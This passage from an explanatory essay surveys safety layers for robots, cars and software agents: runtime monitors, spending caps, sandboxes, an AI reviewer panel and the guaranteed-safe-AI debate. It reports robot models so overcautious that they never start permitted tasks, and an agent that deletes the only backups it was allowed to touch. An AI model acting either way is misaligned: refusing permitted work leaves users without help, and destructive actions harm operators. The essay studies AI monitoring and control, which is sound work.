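Models can also be too cautious. On the physical robot, none of the four better models managed to move a cleaver around a person's hand or hand over a small knife, with or without the checks. In many of these runs, the robot never started the movement.

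Google DeepMind combines checks on meaning with physical and operational safeguards. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. This approach is sensible, but it fully protects against a hazard only if the layers cover each other's gaps. A force limit doesn't prevent a robot from putting a phone in water, so the learned check on meaning may be the only safeguard against that hazard.

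### Harm that builds up over permitted steps

In one of Zhu and colleagues' simulated runs, Gemini 4 Argon put several pills into a cup for a user who could take only one. It moved the second pill as gently as the first. A layer that responds only to current readings can't detect this harm, because the danger depends on the total number of pills. In another of their tasks, the robot is asked to move a pan that is being heated onto a wooden board, and then to hand the pan to the user. An ordinary camera can't detect that the pan is hot, so the robot has to remember that it was being heated.

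A little memory often solves the problem. A counter that allows one pill a day is as easy to check as a bump sensor, as long as someone knows pills need counting and the robot can recognise them.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) studies a similar problem in simulated cars. Each car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of forbidden areas and reach a goal before its fuel ran out. Tsai and Hariri introduced faults into the high-level commands, for example by making the car skip a checkpoint.

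A command can be safe for everyone on the road and still make the car's mission impossible. Suppose a car has fuel for 20 kilometres, the checkpoint it missed is 5 kilometres behind it, and the goal is 12 kilometres beyond that checkpoint. If the car turns back now, it needs fuel for 17 kilometres. If it first drives another m kilometres, it will need fuel for 17 + m kilometres and have enough for only 20 − m, so the mission becomes impossible after 1.5 kilometres. Nothing about the car's speed or its distance from other cars changes at that point.

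Tsai and Hariri's monitor simulates each command several steps ahead and rejects it if the car would become unsafe or the mission impossible. A fallback controller then slows the car and keeps it in its lane. They ran each arrangement 108 times:

| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Entered a forbidden area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
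| Present state of the mission | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Predicted driving safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The zero for Simplex is unsurprising, since it had no information about the mission. The third monitor is a more informative comparison because it had the mission rules. It detected many faults, but too late to complete any more missions. The predictive monitor completed 52% of missions when it looked one step ahead and 72% with four steps, but only 73% with eight.

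In all 30 runs that the predictive monitor failed to save, the fallback controller had already taken over. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the main weakness was in recovery. A car can't return to a missed checkpoint by slowing down in its lane, so the escape premise failed even when the monitor had detected the fault. A mission-level layer needs a fallback that can plan a new route, which makes the layer much less simple.

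### Harm that arises between machines

Suppose one cleaning robot pours bleach into a bucket and another adds an acidic descaler. Either product is acceptable alone, but together they release chlorine gas. If each robot has its own monitor that checks only that robot's actions, neither monitor will detect the hazard.

Schneider's analysis explains why adding more monitors of this kind doesn't help. Several monitors together enforce the conjunction of their separate rules. If A₁ is the set of runs that the first monitor accepts and A₂ the set that the second accepts, the pair permits every combination in A₁ × A₂. If using bleach is in A₁ and using descaler is in A₂, the pair also permits mixing them. Separate monitors can prevent the mixture only by banning the first robot from ever using bleach or the second from ever using descaler.

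A shared record of what is in each bucket would let the reactive layer detect more harms, but both layers would then depend on that record and the network that carries it. Keeping only one of the two products in the building is simpler and needs no monitor. The relays in the Iberian blackout were similarly limited because none measured how many other plants were disconnecting.

### Safety layers for software agents

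A reactive layer can immediately stop an AI agent that manages files, payments or servers by refusing its next command, so it doesn't have to act early as a car's brakes do. But a deletion or a payment may take only milliseconds, and stopping the agent afterwards doesn't undo it. The layer therefore has to check commands before the system carries them out.

Permission checks are the simplest version. A monitor uses a list of the files an agent may read and those it may change, and blocks everything else. This is a safety property, so a halting monitor can enforce it, but only if it intercepts every route to the protected action. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some deeply buried, and that the rule must cover them all. Software may have hundreds of such routes, far more than the small number of motors in a robot.

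A cap on total spending limits harm that builds up over many payments, whereas a limit of $50 per payment still allows a thousand payments. With a cap of $200 a day, the monitor stores the day's total s and allows a payment p only if s + p ≤ 200. This bounds the loss without the monitor having to judge what the agent is buying. If five agents share the $200, they need either a common total or a separate cap of $40 each. The cap limits only money, so it can still allow a cheap purchase that is harmful.

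A sandbox is an environment that cuts the agent off from other systems, much as a fence separates a factory robot from people. Both protect best when whatever is inside has little need to reach outside.

Designers can also make actions reversible. If a system keeps deleted files for 30 days, a wrong deletion is usually only a nuisance. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes gives a person or program time to cancel them. Neither measure helps once someone has read a secret.

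### Where checkable rules give way to judgement

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a case that permission checks can't catch. An agent has to free space on a backup disk. It finds a folder named "active", takes the name to mean backups in progress, and deletes the contents, which were the only copies that could restore the database. The agent had permission, and its command was correctly written.

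Their proposed system handles each change to computing infrastructure as follows:

1. The agent submits a structured request, with a record of the information it used.
2. The system scores the possible consequences and chooses a panel of two, four or seven AI reviewers. They come from different model families and have different roles, such as security or backup.
3. Each reviewer votes. The weighted approvals must pass a threshold that rises with the score, and reviewers in critical roles can veto the request.
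4. A separate gate checks the signatures, the choice of reviewers, and that the votes apply to this request and the current state of the system. Only then does it allow the change.

The consequence score is

R = 1 − (1 − R₀)(1 − ηU), where R₀ = max(B·P, γI, λD).

B is the share of the system affected, P the level of privilege, I irreversibility, D the sensitivity of the data, and U how incomplete the evidence is. The other letters are constants that the operator sets. Because the formula takes a maximum, an irreversible deletion scores highly even if it affects only one small disk. With γ = 0.9 and I = 1, R₀ is at least 0.9, whatever the other values are.

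The fourth step is a checkable rule. He and Yu prove that, if the keys are secure and every change has to go through the gate, no change can pass without valid votes from the right panel. The vote itself is a probabilistic judgement, and they explicitly don't claim that an approved change is safe.

They tested the system on invented scenarios, built from templates and partly based on public incidents:

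| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel from one model family | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed panel's result is impressive, but it comes from 120 unsafe scenarios, each run five times, and He and Yu wrote the scenarios, labels and rules. An agent that proposed ten unsafe changes a day would still get about one approved each month. The result also depends on reviewers making different mistakes. When He and Yu simulated fully correlated errors, the panel approved 8.4% of unsafe changes.

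The fixed rules did badly partly because they received the structured request but not the evidence behind it. The gate can check a rule such as "Never delete a backup unless another verified copy exists" if it can look up the other copies. Engineers should therefore check what information a rule lacks before replacing it with a judgement. A rule that needs only a lookup can stay in the small layer, and the panel can handle questions such as whether opening a firewall is a proportionate response to a fault.

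### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious answer in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or bounds the probability that it does. Simplex has the same parts on a small scale, with a model of one machine and a set of unsafe states.

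Supporters of safety proofs argue that testing can never rule out rare failures in a very capable system, while a proof covers every case in the model. People would have to check the model and the specification but not the AI's reasoning, and AI could help write the model, the specification and the proof.

Critics accept that such proofs are possible but doubt that they would cover the harms that matter most. A proof applies to the model, and nobody has a model of human bodies, households or economies that is nearly as accurate as a model of a braking car. The specification is also hard to write, because "the robot causes no harm" has to become a mathematical statement, and the example of the phone in the water shows how much that statement would have to include. Supporters can reply that a deliberately cautious model can allow for a wide range of outcomes, and that the method can start in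 narrow areas. But a very cautious model may rule out most useful actions, as the overcautious filters in earlier examples did.

The critics are more convincing about open-ended settings such as homes. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues still wrote their robot's safety policy as a prompt in ordinary language, and a learned model applied it. The supporters' case is stronger where people can write down what counts as failure, as Tsai and Hariri did with checkpoints, forbidden areas and fuel. Better verifiers would make proofs easier in those settings, but they wouldn't detect hazards missing from the specification, such as a stove.
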